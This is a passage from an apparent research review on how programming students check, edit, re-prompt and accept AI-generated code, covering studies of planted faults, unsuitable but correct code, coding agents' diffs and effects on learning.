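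The researchers also asked what students did when the code was wrong. The most common answers among 174 students were clarifying the request and looking at the exercise again. Fewer said they had traced the code or studied the failed tests. Some pasted the failed test into the next prompt, and one student said this mostly worked. Others wanted to edit the code themselves, and one student complained that prompting "felt like it needed more work than just writing the code itself".

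Prompting was harder in these exercises than it is in most courses because the assistant couldn't see the exercise, and students worked from pictures or examples instead of text they could paste. With ordinary homework, students can give the assistant every stated requirement at once, so fewer failures should come from missing information.

### How often students edited

In the study that included the `process_list` session, Pădurean and colleagues used the same kind of exercise but let students edit the code. They recorded 13,305 interactions by 355 students during a three-day lab in a first Python course at the University of Auckland. Students prompted GPT-4o mini, ran its code against hidden tests, and could open the code in an editor at any point. Three basic exercises, including one on counting negative numbers, were compulsory, and six harder ones were optional.

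| Exercises | Students who tried them | Students who edited code at least once | Sessions with an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic functions | 354 | 31% | 16% |
| Advanced functions | 135 | 40% | 26% |
| Classes and functions | 53 | 47% | 28% |

Students mostly edited after running the assistant's code and seeing it fail. They often changed just one line, and few more messages followed in that session (one student's work on one exercise). The researchers call this "last-mile repair". The students who chose the optional exercises may have been unusual, but the pattern was the same among the 52 who tried exercises at all three levels.

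Students viewed editing more favorably than these figures suggest. When asked which combination worked best, 45% chose an equal mix of prompting and editing, and another 25% preferred mostly or only editing. One student described writing code by hand for questions they knew how to do and prompting for the rest. This means relying on the assistant where the student is least able to check it, although it sounds like a sensible way to learn.

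Stronger students edited code less often. The researchers divided the class by average score on three supervised programming tests taken without AI. On the basic exercises, the 180 higher scorers edited code in 9.6% of sessions and the 150 lower scorers in 21.5%. The higher scorers also needed fewer messages to reach a solution. The researchers suspect that these students wrote better prompts early on and so had less to repair, but they call this speculative because they did not analyze the prompts. Their explanation fits what Lucchetti and colleagues found about missing information.

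These percentages don't show that stronger students are less willing to edit, because they include sessions in which the first code worked and there was nothing to repair. Suppose the assistant's code failed in 30% of the stronger students' sessions and 65% of the weaker students'. Both groups would have edited in about a third of the sessions where they had a reason to. The paper doesn't report how often the code failed for each group, so either group could have been more likely to edit when there was a reason to. The increase on harder exercises has the same problem, since code that fails more often gives students more chances to edit.

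The rate of editing alone doesn't show whether oversight is good or bad. A student who made no edits may have read correct code carefully and kept it, run the code unread and found that it worked, re-prompted until something passed, or given up. A high rate isn't clearly better, since the learners that Kazemitabaar and colleagues studied sometimes broke working code by editing it. A better measure would show how often students repaired faulty code and how often they left correct code alone.

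### What students did with planted faults

In the Auckland experiment with 917 students in a C course, Pădurean and colleagues added bugs to the assistant's working code, because an assistant that is usually right gives researchers few faults to study. Each time the assistant wrote code, their system ran it against the hidden tests before the student saw it. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged, with what the researchers call a natural bug. If it passed, the system sent it back to the same model, GPT-4o mini, with instructions to add a realistic bug.

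The model produced five altered versions, and the system gave the student the first one that compiled but failed the tests. If none did both, the student got the original correct code, which happened for about one in seven correct answers. In one common alteration, a loop started one position past the end of the array. In another, a sorting function compared numbers the wrong way round.

This produced 2,636 sessions and 6,071 responses to faulty code, split almost evenly between natural and planted faults. The table shows what students did when the first code they received for an exercise was faulty.

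| | Planted fault | Natural fault |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 68% | 45% |
| Re-prompted first | 31% | 52% |
| Success after editing | 92% | 63% |
| Success after re-prompting | 88% | 43% |

Students also made larger edits after natural faults, changing a median of 24 characters compared with 4 after planted ones. When they re-prompted after a natural fault, they most often corrected the function's name, inputs or return type, or added something missing from the task description. After a planted fault, they were more likely to suggest how to fix the code.

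The success rates for editing and re-prompting are not comparable, because the researchers had to define them differently. An edit counted as successful if the student got the code to pass before sending another prompt, however many attempts that took. A re-prompt counted as successful if the assistant's next answer was correct before the system altered it, so most students counted in the 88% received another faulty program. They had asked for the right thing, but in this experiment they could rarely finish without editing.

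### Why the comparison does not show cause and effect

Pădurean and colleagues do not conclude from these results that planted faults lead students to edit or are easier to fix, because the system could plant a fault only after the assistant had produced correct code. By then, the student's prompt had already worked and the program was one small change away from passing. A natural fault often meant that the prompt had described the task wrongly or incompletely, so the whole program might need rewriting. The students may also have differed, since those who write good prompts may be better at editing.

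Natural and planted faults also came from a different mix of exercises. GPT-4o mini seldom got binary addition right from students' first prompts, so that exercise produced many natural faults and hardly any planted ones. By the paper's counts, binary addition and sorting part of an array together account for about 37% of the natural faults in the table but only 8% of the planted ones. Some of the difference in editing could therefore come from comparing hard exercises with easy ones. On the two easiest exercises, counting negatives and finding the last zero, students were clearly more likely to edit after a planted fault than after a natural one. On two of the harder ones, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and binary addition had too few planted faults to test.

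Students could also learn from one exercise to the next. Someone who repeatedly re-prompted on the counting exercise and kept getting faulty code might well go straight to the editor on the next one. The researchers suggest a follow-up that would plant faults for only some students. This would show how planted faults affect students' behavior, although it wouldn't make natural and planted faults equally hard to repair.

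### Repairing a fault is not the same as finding one

Students in this experiment were warned at the start, and they also saw a failed test for every fault, natural or planted. The experiment therefore measured how well they repaired code they knew was wrong, and it can't show how many would have noticed the fault without the test.

Both abilities matter, because a student has to notice a fault before repairing it. Student A in the earlier example rejected a third of the flawed code. If A repaired 92% of the faults they noticed, A would fix only about 31% of all the flawed code. Perfect repairs would raise that to 33%. The 92% covers only students who chose to edit, so it may be too high for students in general. Less confident students may have re-prompted instead.

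The experiment also can't show how often students would have doubted good code. Some students received correct programs, but these passed the hidden tests, so the students had no decision to make. The Python lab has the same limitation. Students there mostly edited code after a failed run, so their edits show what students do after the tests have found a problem.

### Asking for the same fix again and again

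Re-prompting works badly when the assistant can't solve the problem, which was usually the case with the crash exercise that Rahe and Maalej gave their Hamburg students. The obvious way to cause the crash, passing in an empty value, did not work, so students had to trace the code to find out why. Only 8.8% of the 80 solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote for this part were correct.

Many students got stuck in a loop of submitting wrong code, asking the chatbot for a solution or a fix, copying some of the result, and submitting wrong code again. Two students each asked for a fix 13 times. If every answer had an independent 8.8% chance of being right, a student would need about 11 answers on average, but the actual answers were probably less varied than independent ones would be. In just over half of the cases where students used the chatbot between two submissions, the later submission behaved exactly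 like code the chatbot had written. Only two prompts were requests to explain a generated answer that had turned out to be wrong.

The researchers call copying code this way apparent "work avoidance", which seems a little harsh. None of the 23 students who used the chatbot submitted its code on their first attempt, and most had made at least two attempts before asking it for code. They seem to have asked after getting stuck, when they were also in a poor position to judge the answer.

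A chatbot gave one student a correct solution, but the function's first line contained `static`, a Java keyword the course had not yet covered, and the marking system rejected it. The student pasted in the error message, and the chatbot removed the word. But the student copied only the inside of the new function and left the old first line in place. They then told the chatbot that the error was still there and asked for several unrelated changes. They submitted a correct version nine minutes after first receiving one. Even when asking again produces a working fix, a student may have to compare the two programs to see what changed.

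After several failed attempts, another student received a reply that the exercise's code had no fault to trigger. The student decided that the task was impossible and the experiment was a psychological trick, and left. In ten sessions, the chatbot's replies included apologies for its mistakes, up to 14 times in one session. Rahe and Maalej think the apologies may have kept students in the loop, because earlier research found that people keep more trust in an automated system when its errors are explained. They did not test this idea on their own students.

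Lucchetti and colleagues found similar loops when students could only re-prompt. Some students changed their prompt and got code that gave the same wrong results as an earlier version. These students eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for students who never looped. About three quarters of the changes made inside loops only reworded the prompt or adjusted its level of detail, usually while a fact the assistant needed was still missing. Of the 44 attempts that escaped a loop, 33 did so by adding a fact or more detail. Harder problems probably cause both loops and failures, so looping may explain only part of the gap in success rates.

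Students who kept trying did not always succeed. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), which describes the experiment that produced these prompts, reports that students eventually solved an average of 57% of their problems. One student solved a problem on the 32nd attempt, while another gave up on one after 26 attempts.

Loops like those Rahe and Maalej saw should be rarer on beginners' exercises in 2026, because the best assistants can solve nearly all such exercises. Loops caused by missing information may persist for longer. A better model can fill in more of what a student left out, but it has no basis for choosing two decimal places if nobody has mentioned that the teacher wants them.

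### How little of the editing changes AI code

Students who do edit generated code appear to change little of it. Editrail is a tool that shows teachers, on a timeline, which parts of a program a student typed and which came from an AI. To test it, Zhang, Jhou and colleagues (2026), in *Editrail*, recorded 20 people writing two Python programs each, with GitHub Copilot available and 20 minutes per program. The 40 recordings break down as follows:

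| Type of edit | Share of all recorded edits |
|---|---|
| Code the person wrote | 62.67% |
| Copilot's line completions | 14.91% |
| The person's changes to AI-generated code | 7.25% |
| Code pasted directly from the AI | 1.31% |

The rest were actions such as opening and saving files. About one in ten of the edits people typed themselves changed AI code.

This does not mean that people left 90% of the AI's code alone, because the tool recorded edits keystroke by keystroke. Typing one line by hand can count as dozens of edits, while pasting in a whole function may count as one. A repair like changing `<=` to `<` would add little to the count, however important it was. The participants' experience ranged from under three months to nine years, and several were doctoral students or working programmers. The researchers also told half of them to use AI only when stuck, which must have increased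 the share of code they wrote themselves. The AI's share of the edits ranged from 4% to 99% across participants.

Students almost never edit code by hand when an agent writes the whole program. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) watched 19 students build a budgeting app on Replit, a website where students describe an app and AI tools write it. Of about 1,830 recorded actions, 13 were direct edits, made by five students. The others relied on prompts to change the program, and 61% of all prompts were attempts to fix a problem. Among students in an introductory course, an average of 29% of prompts gave the AI almost no information, such as "it's still not working", compared with 8% among students in an advanced course.

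## Correct code that does not suit the task

Most of the edits and re-prompts described so far came after generated code had failed. But students also object to correct code when it doesn't suit the task, the project or the person who has to work with it.

Students judge whether code is correct by comparing it with the exercise. Whether it suits the task depends on things the exercise may not mention, such as what the course has covered or how the rest of the program works.

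### Three kinds of unsuitable code

In the experiment described in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, several different prompts produced this function, which raises every number in a list to a given power:

```python
def exp(lst, val):
    return [i ** val for i in lst]
```

The second line uses a list comprehension, a compact way to build one list from another. Wellesley College taught list comprehensions in its first course, but Oberlin College did not. Although generated code containing one is equally correct at both colleges, 20 of 33 Wellesley students said it was like code they would write themselves, compared with 9 of 24 at Oberlin. With so few students, the gap could be due to chance.

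The next function returns the right answer but also does something nobody asked for:

```python
def count_negatives(numbers):
    count = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n < 0:
            count = count + 1
    print("Found", count, "negative numbers")
    return count
```

The code will pass a test that checks only the returned value. The extra message is harmless in a small exercise, but a program that calls the function a thousand times will display a thousand messages. If the exercise had said that the function must display nothing, the same line would make the code incorrect. Whether the code is incorrect or just unsuitable therefore depends partly on what the teacher wrote down. Professional developers also dislike unnecessary additions. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) cites research in which overengineering was a leading reason for undoing changes made by coding agents.

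Code can also ignore the conventions of the program it joins. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, describe an agent that fixed a fault in Django, a toolkit for building websites, and added a test. The first line below is a simplified version of the agent's test, and the second follows Django's rules:

```python
self.assertTrue(all(results))
self.assertIs(all(results), True)
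```

`all` only returns true or false, so the two lines have the same effect here. The agent's line is unsuitable only because Django's developers have agreed to write such tests the other way.

Dang and colleagues turned the written rules of 12 projects into 823 automatic checks, some of them about how contributors work and describe their changes. Across 500 tasks, agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. Some rules contradict those of other projects. Django requires contributors to put an issue number in the message describing a change, while Flask forbids it, so no one could tell whether such a message was suitable without knowing which project it was for.

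An assistant may also write a function that the program already has. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, tested agents on series of five related tasks. By the fifth task, 50.8% of the series contained duplicated logic, while the share of tests passed had barely changed. Anyone who later finds a fault in one copy has to fix it in the other too.

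### What 145 students objected to

*Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) examines how beginners respond to unsuitable output, using journals that 145 first-year students kept over ten weeks in a software engineering course at the University of Sydney. The course covered requirements, interface design and prototypes, and students used low-code tools, which require little conventional programming. Much of the AI output was therefore design text rather than code.

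Students recorded each prompt they gave an AI, and its answer, in a journal. They rated the answer as perfect, slightly flawed or having major errors, and rated their confidence in judging its accuracy from 1 to 5. If they reported flaws or errors, they had to describe what they did about them. Students had to complete the journals but received no marks for them.

Of the 962 answers, students rated 790 (82%) as perfect, 167 as having minor flaws and 5 as having major errors. They declared 172 interventions on answers in the last two groups. The two researchers independently coded each intervention for what had prompted it, why the student acted, what the student did and how, then settled their disagreements.

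The researchers defined a correctness problem as a factual, logical, technical or formatting error. Fitness problems included answers that were too generic, too complex, incomplete or outside the project's scope. For example, one student designing a workflow for a medical device found that the answer lacked detail about the project, so they gave the AI more information about the device. The researchers coded problems by what the student thought was wrong, whether or not they themselves would have agreed.

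Fitness problems were involved in 128 interventions (74.4%) and correctness problems in 29 (16.9%). The researchers could identify neither in another 26. These counts imply that 11 interventions involved both problems and only 18 involved correctness alone. However, fitness is defined broadly. It could cover an answer that left out a stated requirement, which would usually count as wrong in a programming exercise.

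The researchers could tell what the student had done in 149 cases:

| Student's response | Interventions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Modified the output | 76 | 51.0% |
| Refined the prompt | 42 | 28.2% |
| Asked for clarification | 20 | 13.4% |
| Rejected the output | 11 | 7.4% |

Students who modified the output or refined the prompt mostly wanted the result to fit the project, while those who asked for clarification mostly wanted to understand the output. Of the 172 interventions, 46 were at least partly about matching the marking criteria or other course requirements, while students diagnosed a specific error in only 12.

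Outright rejection was much rarer than in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study, where learners had deleted 36% of the generated code by their next request. Part of the difference comes from how rejections were counted, because a student who refines a prompt may also discard the first answer. Design text may also be easier to salvage than code, because a description that is too general can still serve as a draft, while a beginner may not know what to do with a function that fails.

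Students were less sure of their evaluation when they saw minor flaws. The same student's confidence was on average 0.43 points lower for an answer they rated as slightly flawed than for one they rated as perfect, though only 25 students, a small part of the class, gave both ratings. Shakiba and Chaffey suggest that students who notice a flaw may be unsure how far it extends or what it will lead to. Alternatively, unsure students may choose "minor flaws" as the cautious answer.

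High confidence is weak evidence that a student has caught every error. A student who overlooks an error will rate the answer as perfect, and students were more confident in their perfect ratings. Average confidence was also high (4.6) for the five answers with major errors, but five answers are too few to show whether serious errors are easier to judge.

### Why fitness problems may not be more common

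Nobody checked the 790 answers that students rated as perfect. If students missed an error in one in eight of them, correctness problems would have been as common as the fitness problems they reported. That rate is plausible for beginners, given how badly students in Zi and colleagues' experiment read faulty code. The 74.4% therefore covers the problems students noticed and reported, which may differ from the actual problems.

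The journal form could also have distorted the figures. Students who rated an answer as perfect did not have to describe an intervention. The form also asked about accuracy, so a student who shortened a true but long-winded answer could reasonably have rated it perfect, which would hide a fitness problem. These omissions affect both kinds of problem, and there is no way to tell which was under-reported more.

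What students notice probably depends most on the course. A description of what users want from an app can be vague or out of scope, but a test can seldom show that it is wrong. *Commenting with Copilot*, by contrast, covers a second-year Java course in Auckland, where students wrote comments to make Copilot reproduce short programs and automated tests checked the results. In 1,158 reflections on the activity, 409 students mentioned that output could be incomplete or wrong, 99 mentioned unrequested code and 25 mentioned an unfamiliar style that made code harder to maintain. These were general remarks rather than reports on particular answers, so the proportions are not directly comparable with Sydney's. Still, students seem to pay more attention to whether output suits the task when their work is about design, and to whether it is correct when tests keep failing.

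### Adding features to an existing program

In larger programs, students also have to consider how generated code fits with the existing code. *Learning to Code with Context* (2025) reports that AI output in student projects often did not match the project's structure, although giving the AI access to the project's code substantially reduced the problem. Few students seem to think much about this. In a survey of 150 students reported in *How Do Software Engineering Students Use Generative AI in Real-World Capstone Projects?* (2026), only four comments (2.3%) mentioned consistency across a project, including one warning that otherwise "you end up with 20 different solutions".

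For *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025) recorded ten students at Oregon State University as they added features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. The students were in their third or fourth year, had done well in a web development course and had little or no experience with AI coding assistants. They added one feature without Copilot and then a similar one with it. One feature let users enter a distance in miles or kilometers, and the other let them choose a profile picture. Each feature had three steps, 13 tests and a 30-minute limit. The researchers varied which feature came first.

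| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the first step | 21.4 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of tests passed | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of time writing code | 30% | 20% |
| Share of time searching or viewing code | 27% | 22% |
| Share of time on tests | 4% | 8% |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, but those in the last two were not. The researchers describe a shift from writing code to verifying it, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Students always used Copilot second, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing the application better by then.

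The researchers didn't ask students to explain each suggestion they accepted or rejected, so the evidence on how they judged suggestions comes from the recordings and exit interviews. Under the instructions, a step was finished when all its tests passed. The tests checked what the application displayed, how it behaved and whether it saved data, so a student who pasted in a clumsy duplicate of an existing function could have passed them all. With Copilot, students spent 21.3% of their code-writing time pasting from its chat window and 3.7% modifying suggestions they had just accepted.

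The four students who passed the most tests spent a much smaller share of their code-writing time pasting from the chat than the other six did. Shihab and colleagues think these students may have been more selective. However, the researchers grouped students by their test results, including results from the session without Copilot, so the four may have been better programmers who needed less code from the chat.

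In the interviews, some students said they had trouble placing code they hadn't written, even though the instructions named the files to edit. "You don't know where to put it", one said. Another thought that someone who didn't understand the application might be slightly better off without Copilot, because they would have to think about what belonged where. But a third said Copilot made it easier to find the right place to edit.

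In the later study by Qiao and colleagues, which used the same application, one student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored 5 out of 15 on questions about the application. Another passed nine tests but got no points on questions about the effects of removing parts of the existing code. People need to be able to answer questions like these to judge whether new code will disrupt the rest of a program.

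### Judging fitness without judging correctness

Someone who can't judge whether code is correct can still partly judge whether it suits the task. Students know roughly what their course has covered and what they asked for. An Oberlin student can see that a list comprehension is unfamiliar without working out what it does, and the Sydney student didn't need programming expertise to see that the answer lacked details about the medical device.

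But how familiar code looks is a poor guide to whether it works. In the experiment with the Wellesley and Oberlin students, about 21% of the programs that students described as like their own had failed at least one test. Unfamiliar code can also mislead students, as when one in Zi and colleagues' study mistook recursion for an error.

Judging whether code fits an existing program is harder than judging whether it is correct, because it takes the same reading skills plus knowledge of the project. A student has to understand both the new function and the existing one to notice that they do the same thing. They also have to know what other parts of the program depend on to see that the new function will disrupt them. Written rules can help with simple conventions, such as how Django's developers write tests, but not with most questions about how parts of a program interact.

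None of these studies compared students' judgements of suitability with an expert's, so we don't know how accurate the students were. Most likely, novices can often recognize output that doesn't meet their own needs, but can't reliably tell whether code suits a program they don't understand.

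## When an agent writes most of the program

Most of the students described so far judged one function or one suggestion at a time. A coding agent can change several files after a single prompt, and the student then has to decide about all the changes together.

Many agents present their work as a diff, a list of the lines they want to remove and add. Suppose the function that counts negative numbers belongs to a program that reads its numbers from a file. A student asks an agent to stop the program from counting zeros, and the agent proposes this:

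```diff
counting.py
-        if n <= 0:
+        if n < 0:

loading.py
-        numbers.append(float(line))
+        numbers.append(round(float(line)))
```

The lines marked with a plus would replace those marked with a minus. The first change fixes the fault. The second, which the student didn't ask for, rounds every number as the program reads it, so −0.4 becomes 0 and no longer counts as negative. A test that uses only whole numbers would not reveal this problem.

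Clicking "Accept All" lets in a new fault along with the repair, and rejecting everything loses the repair. To keep only the repair, the student has to look at each file and decide on it separately.

Larger batches make this harder. If each of ten changes had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all ten would be right only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). A student who accepted every batch would therefore let in at least one fault about 40% of the time. Real faults probably cluster, so fewer batches would contain any, but those that did would contain more on average.

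Some tools hide the code unless the student opens it, so the student judges the running program rather than the code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" for this way of programming in a February 2025 post, which Geng and colleagues reproduce. He wrote that he always accepts all changes without reading the diffs, and called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Karpathy could step in when something broke, but a beginner often can't.

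### How well students knew their own programs

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether students understand a program that an agent has written for them. They studied 54 computer science students from two American universities. Most were graduate students, and the group had been coding for more than five years on average.

Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board, in which players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column. The code was in three files, for the page's structure, its appearance and the rules of the game. The researchers randomly gave half of the students an agent that edited these files and showed the changes as diffs. The other half got a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write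 the program themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. The students then took an unannounced quiz of 12 questions about their own program. They could not look at their code, apart from short extracts in the questions.

| Type of question | Correct answers, agent | Correct answers, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
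| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Overall, the agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. When they had to pick their own code from two snippets, they chose correctly only a little more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

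That question exaggerates the harm. People remember what they typed, and they can understand a program without remembering its exact wording. The false snippets may also have looked more like the agent's code than a student's, because another language model wrote them. The 23-point gap in explaining what code was for is better evidence that agent users understood less.

The last row is the most relevant to oversight, because a student who reviews a change has to predict its effects. The two groups did equally well on these questions. The researchers suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how their website behaved. The first explanation is doubtful, since chatbot users found these questions harder than any other type.

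It was also harder to judge agent users' skill from their finished games. Chatbot users who had done better on an initial web programming test built better games. With the agent, weaker and stronger students submitted equally good games, but the stronger ones understood theirs better, which a teacher who marked only the games would not have seen.

These students had a fair idea of how much they understood, unlike some of the students in Prather and colleagues' C++ study. Agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did, and ratings in both groups tended to match scores. The students still preferred the agent. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." Another rarely reviewed the changes, despite expecting this to be harmful in the long run.

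### Accepting changes in bulk

Balepur and colleagues recorded how the 27 agent users responded to each set of edits. Students could accept all the edits at once, accept them file by file, reject them, or rewrite them. If they sent another prompt instead, the system accepted the edits automatically.

| Response to the edits | Share of responses | Students who did this | Their average quiz score |
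|---|---|---|---|
| Sent another prompt (automatic acceptance) | 5.3% | 6 | 61.5% |
| Clicked "Accept All" | 49.2% | 20 | 66.4% |
| Accepted files one by one | 13.6% | 7 | 77.7% |
| Rejected or changed the edits | 31.8% | 15 | 66.1% |

Students accepted the whole set of files in more than half of the cases, though purely automatic acceptance was rare. Of the students who used the agent, the seven who accepted files one by one understood their programs best, but even they scored below the chatbot group, which averaged about 84% across the four types of question.

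The experiment can't show that reviewing each file improves understanding, because the researchers randomly assigned the tools, not the ways of reviewing. Students who accepted files one by one had also scored higher on the initial test (71%) than those who let the system accept edits automatically (60%). The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for this, but they call the analysis exploratory, some of the groups are tiny, and many students appear in more than one row. Understanding could also lead to reviewing, because a student who already follows the code has more reason to look at each file. Clicks are also a poor record of reading, since a student can study every line and then click "Accept All".

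Students who rejected or changed the agent's edits understood their programs no better than those who clicked "Accept All", so intervening often is not a reliable sign that a student understands the code. Some may have rejected edits because their game had visibly stopped working.

The link between prompts and understanding is just as hard to interpret. About 79% of the 152 prompts copied the task's requirements. The nine students who translated the requirements into programming terms averaged 74% on the quiz, compared with 65% for the 25 who copied them. The researchers write that copying was associated with the lowest understanding, but the six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored slightly lower, at 63.5%. These students probably asked for explanations because they were already confused, and the explanations are unlikely to have reduced their understanding.

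### Changing the program without the agent

After the quiz, students had 20 minutes to add three features to their games: a win for occupying all four corners, colored symbols and a reset button. Everyone had to use the limited chatbot. Only 16% said they had expected that they would need to change their code later.

The two groups did about equally well, though the agent users should have done worse if understanding were all that mattered. After adjusting for the students' initial skill, the agent users met an estimated 4 percentage points more of the new requirements, but the margin of error runs from 16 points fewer to 24 points more.

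Balepur and colleagues think two effects canceled each other out. Agent users started with more complete games, which helped because it is hard to add a new way of winning to a game that can't yet detect a win. The researchers estimate that this added about 18 points, while weaker understanding subtracted about 20. The remaining difference, about 6 points in the agent users' favor, was not distinguishable from zero.

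This explanation is plausible but less well supported than the quiz result. Because the tools were randomly assigned, the experiment can show that the agent improved the first game and lowered quiz scores, but not that lower quiz scores caused trouble with the new features. Students who did well on the quiz may have been more motivated or faster learners, and a 12-question test of web programming would capture only part of those differences. The comparison also slightly favored the chatbot users, who had already spent up to 50 minutes with the tool everyone now had to use, while the agent users got a five-minute warm-up.

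### Judging the program by running it

The 19 students in Geng and colleagues' study had an hour to build budgeting apps on Replit, which doesn't display code by default. About 64% of their actions involved the running app, and only 7% involved code or logs (the messages a program records as it runs). They read code or logs 122 times, much more often than they edited anything.

Students tested their apps constantly, but almost always with ordinary uses, such as entering a normal expense. They ran 1,067 tests of this kind and only 26 with unusual input, such as a negative number or an empty field. Nobody wrote an automated test. A budgeting app could pass all of the ordinary tests and still increase the user's remaining money when someone enters an expense of −50.

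The researchers think many students never got as far as testing unusual cases because basic features kept breaking, so carelessness may not be the main reason those cases went untested. The students had already learned to write tests in their introductory course.

Students accepted 105 proposed code changes and went back to an earlier version seven times. These counts don't give an acceptance rate, because one of Replit's two AI tools changed files without asking, and the researchers didn't count proposals that students ignored. Four students abandoned their first version and started over, three of them because they wanted to give the AI simpler requests. Starting over can be reasonable for someone who doesn't know where the faults are, even though it discards code that works.

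More experienced students were more likely to read the code and write prompts about specific parts of it. Nine of the ten students from the advanced course read some of the code, compared with four of the nine beginners. Seven advanced students and one beginner wrote prompts about specific code. For example, one advanced student asked whether line 118 of a particular file was passing on the right data. The only two beginners who edited any code were also the only two who considered themselves able to build programs of intermediate difficulty. However, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* reports that seniority did not reliably predict professionals' skill in working with AI.

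Students can learn to write more precise prompts within a day. *Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) describes a nine-hour event at a Brazilian university where 31 undergraduates in nine teams built apps mostly by prompting. Four of the teams included students from outside computing. One participant said their team began writing longer, more careful prompts after running into errors. Another team sorted its problems into those a prompt could solve and those that needed manual work, which is possible only if someone on the team can do that work.

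Of the 27 students who answered a survey at the end, 19 said their app was mostly or completely functional. Three thought their app had no bugs, 22 reported a small or moderate number, and two reported severe bugs. About 45% trusted the AI's answers, and 40% thought the code was good and easy to maintain. Most of the students knew their programs were imperfect, but we can't tell from the survey whether they knew what was wrong.

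### Losing track of a semester project

In a project that lasts months, each change builds on earlier ones, including any that nobody understood. Cassee and colleagues heard about this from students who had built a web application in teams in fall 2025. At the start, 20 of the 43 students had no web development experience. The course encouraged them to use AI to write code so they could concentrate on the overall design.

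After the project, the researchers held focus groups with eight of the 16 teams. In one session, the moderator asked what students had done when they couldn't tell whether the AI's answer was right. One said they would try to keep going, another said "Cross your fingers", and four more nodded. A student who had used AI for the parts they knew least about said it "started changing a ton of things at once" and never got those parts to work. Another said the AI worked around old problems instead of solving them, until the code was one fix on top of another.

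Some students asked a different AI model for help when they were stuck. One, who was pressed for time, got much the same answers from the second model as from the first. Another had tried one wrong fix after another from the first model for a database request that kept failing, and the second model immediately found the cause. That student got a working program but hadn't been able to work out the problem themselves.

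A second model is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes. If two models each miss a certain kind of fault 20% of the time, and their misses are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If they always miss the same faults, the second model catches nothing the first one missed, and its agreement may make the student more confident in a wrong answer.

Students also described losing interest in the work. One was ashamed of relying on AI instead of their own knowledge, and others said the project didn't feel like theirs. This loss of interest could weaken oversight further, because someone who no longer cares about a program has little reason to check it. But some students found the project itself pointless, so AI may not be the only cause.

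Other students kept control or regained it. Those who already knew the technologies could tell when the AI was wrong. One team had accepted whatever the AI produced until, in a member's words, it "failed spectacularly" just before the first deadline. All the members then spent three hours watching videos about their framework, the ready-made code their program was built on. They concluded only after this that the AI couldn't handle the framework by itself, and they began to use the AI less.

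Looser deadlines also helped some students. Halfway through the course, the teachers gave a lecture and a lab on working with AI. Several students began having the AI work in small steps they could test, or editing its plan before it wrote any code. Both habits split one large decision into smaller ones that a student has a chance of getting right. Some asked the AI to explain its code line by line, or started a new chat when it went off track.

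These habits depend on knowledge, because a student can edit a plan only if they can see what is wrong with it. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) similarly notes that people may recognize the limits of AI-generated code but lack the skills to address them. The new habits also did not always reduce reliance on AI. One student who had adopted several of them still described relying heavily on it because there was so much code to produce.

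The focus groups can't show how common any of this was. The students were recalling events after the project, and the researchers chose from teams that had volunteered, leaving out those with serious conflicts. Nobody tested whether the students who said they had regained control understood their code. But the accounts revealed problems that barely appeared in the course's multiple-choice surveys. In those surveys, almost everyone said that AI saved time or helped their team reach its goals. The main sign of trouble was that 15 of 37 students after the first phase, and 14 of 38 after the second, disagreed that AI had helped them learn software architecture, the overall design of a program.

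### Learning a new skill with AI

The team that watched the videos recovered by learning the framework. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found in an experiment with 52 programmers that using AI can get in the way of that kind of learning. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

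Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. In the first, they wrote a timer that displayed each passing second while other functions ran. In the second, they retrieved records and handled any that were missing. All participants could use instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI. Unlike the students in Balepur and colleagues' study, they knew the quiz was coming, but they had been told to work as fast as they could.

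In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a limited chatbot partly to avoid this.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (0.74 standard deviations), a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The paper describes this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without it.

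In return, the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all 26 people with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The largest gap was on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill most directly involved in checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more practice. Those people typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors involved Trio itself. This explanation fits the results, but Shen and Tamkin did not test it by varying the number of errors.

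They also watched recordings of the AI group and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
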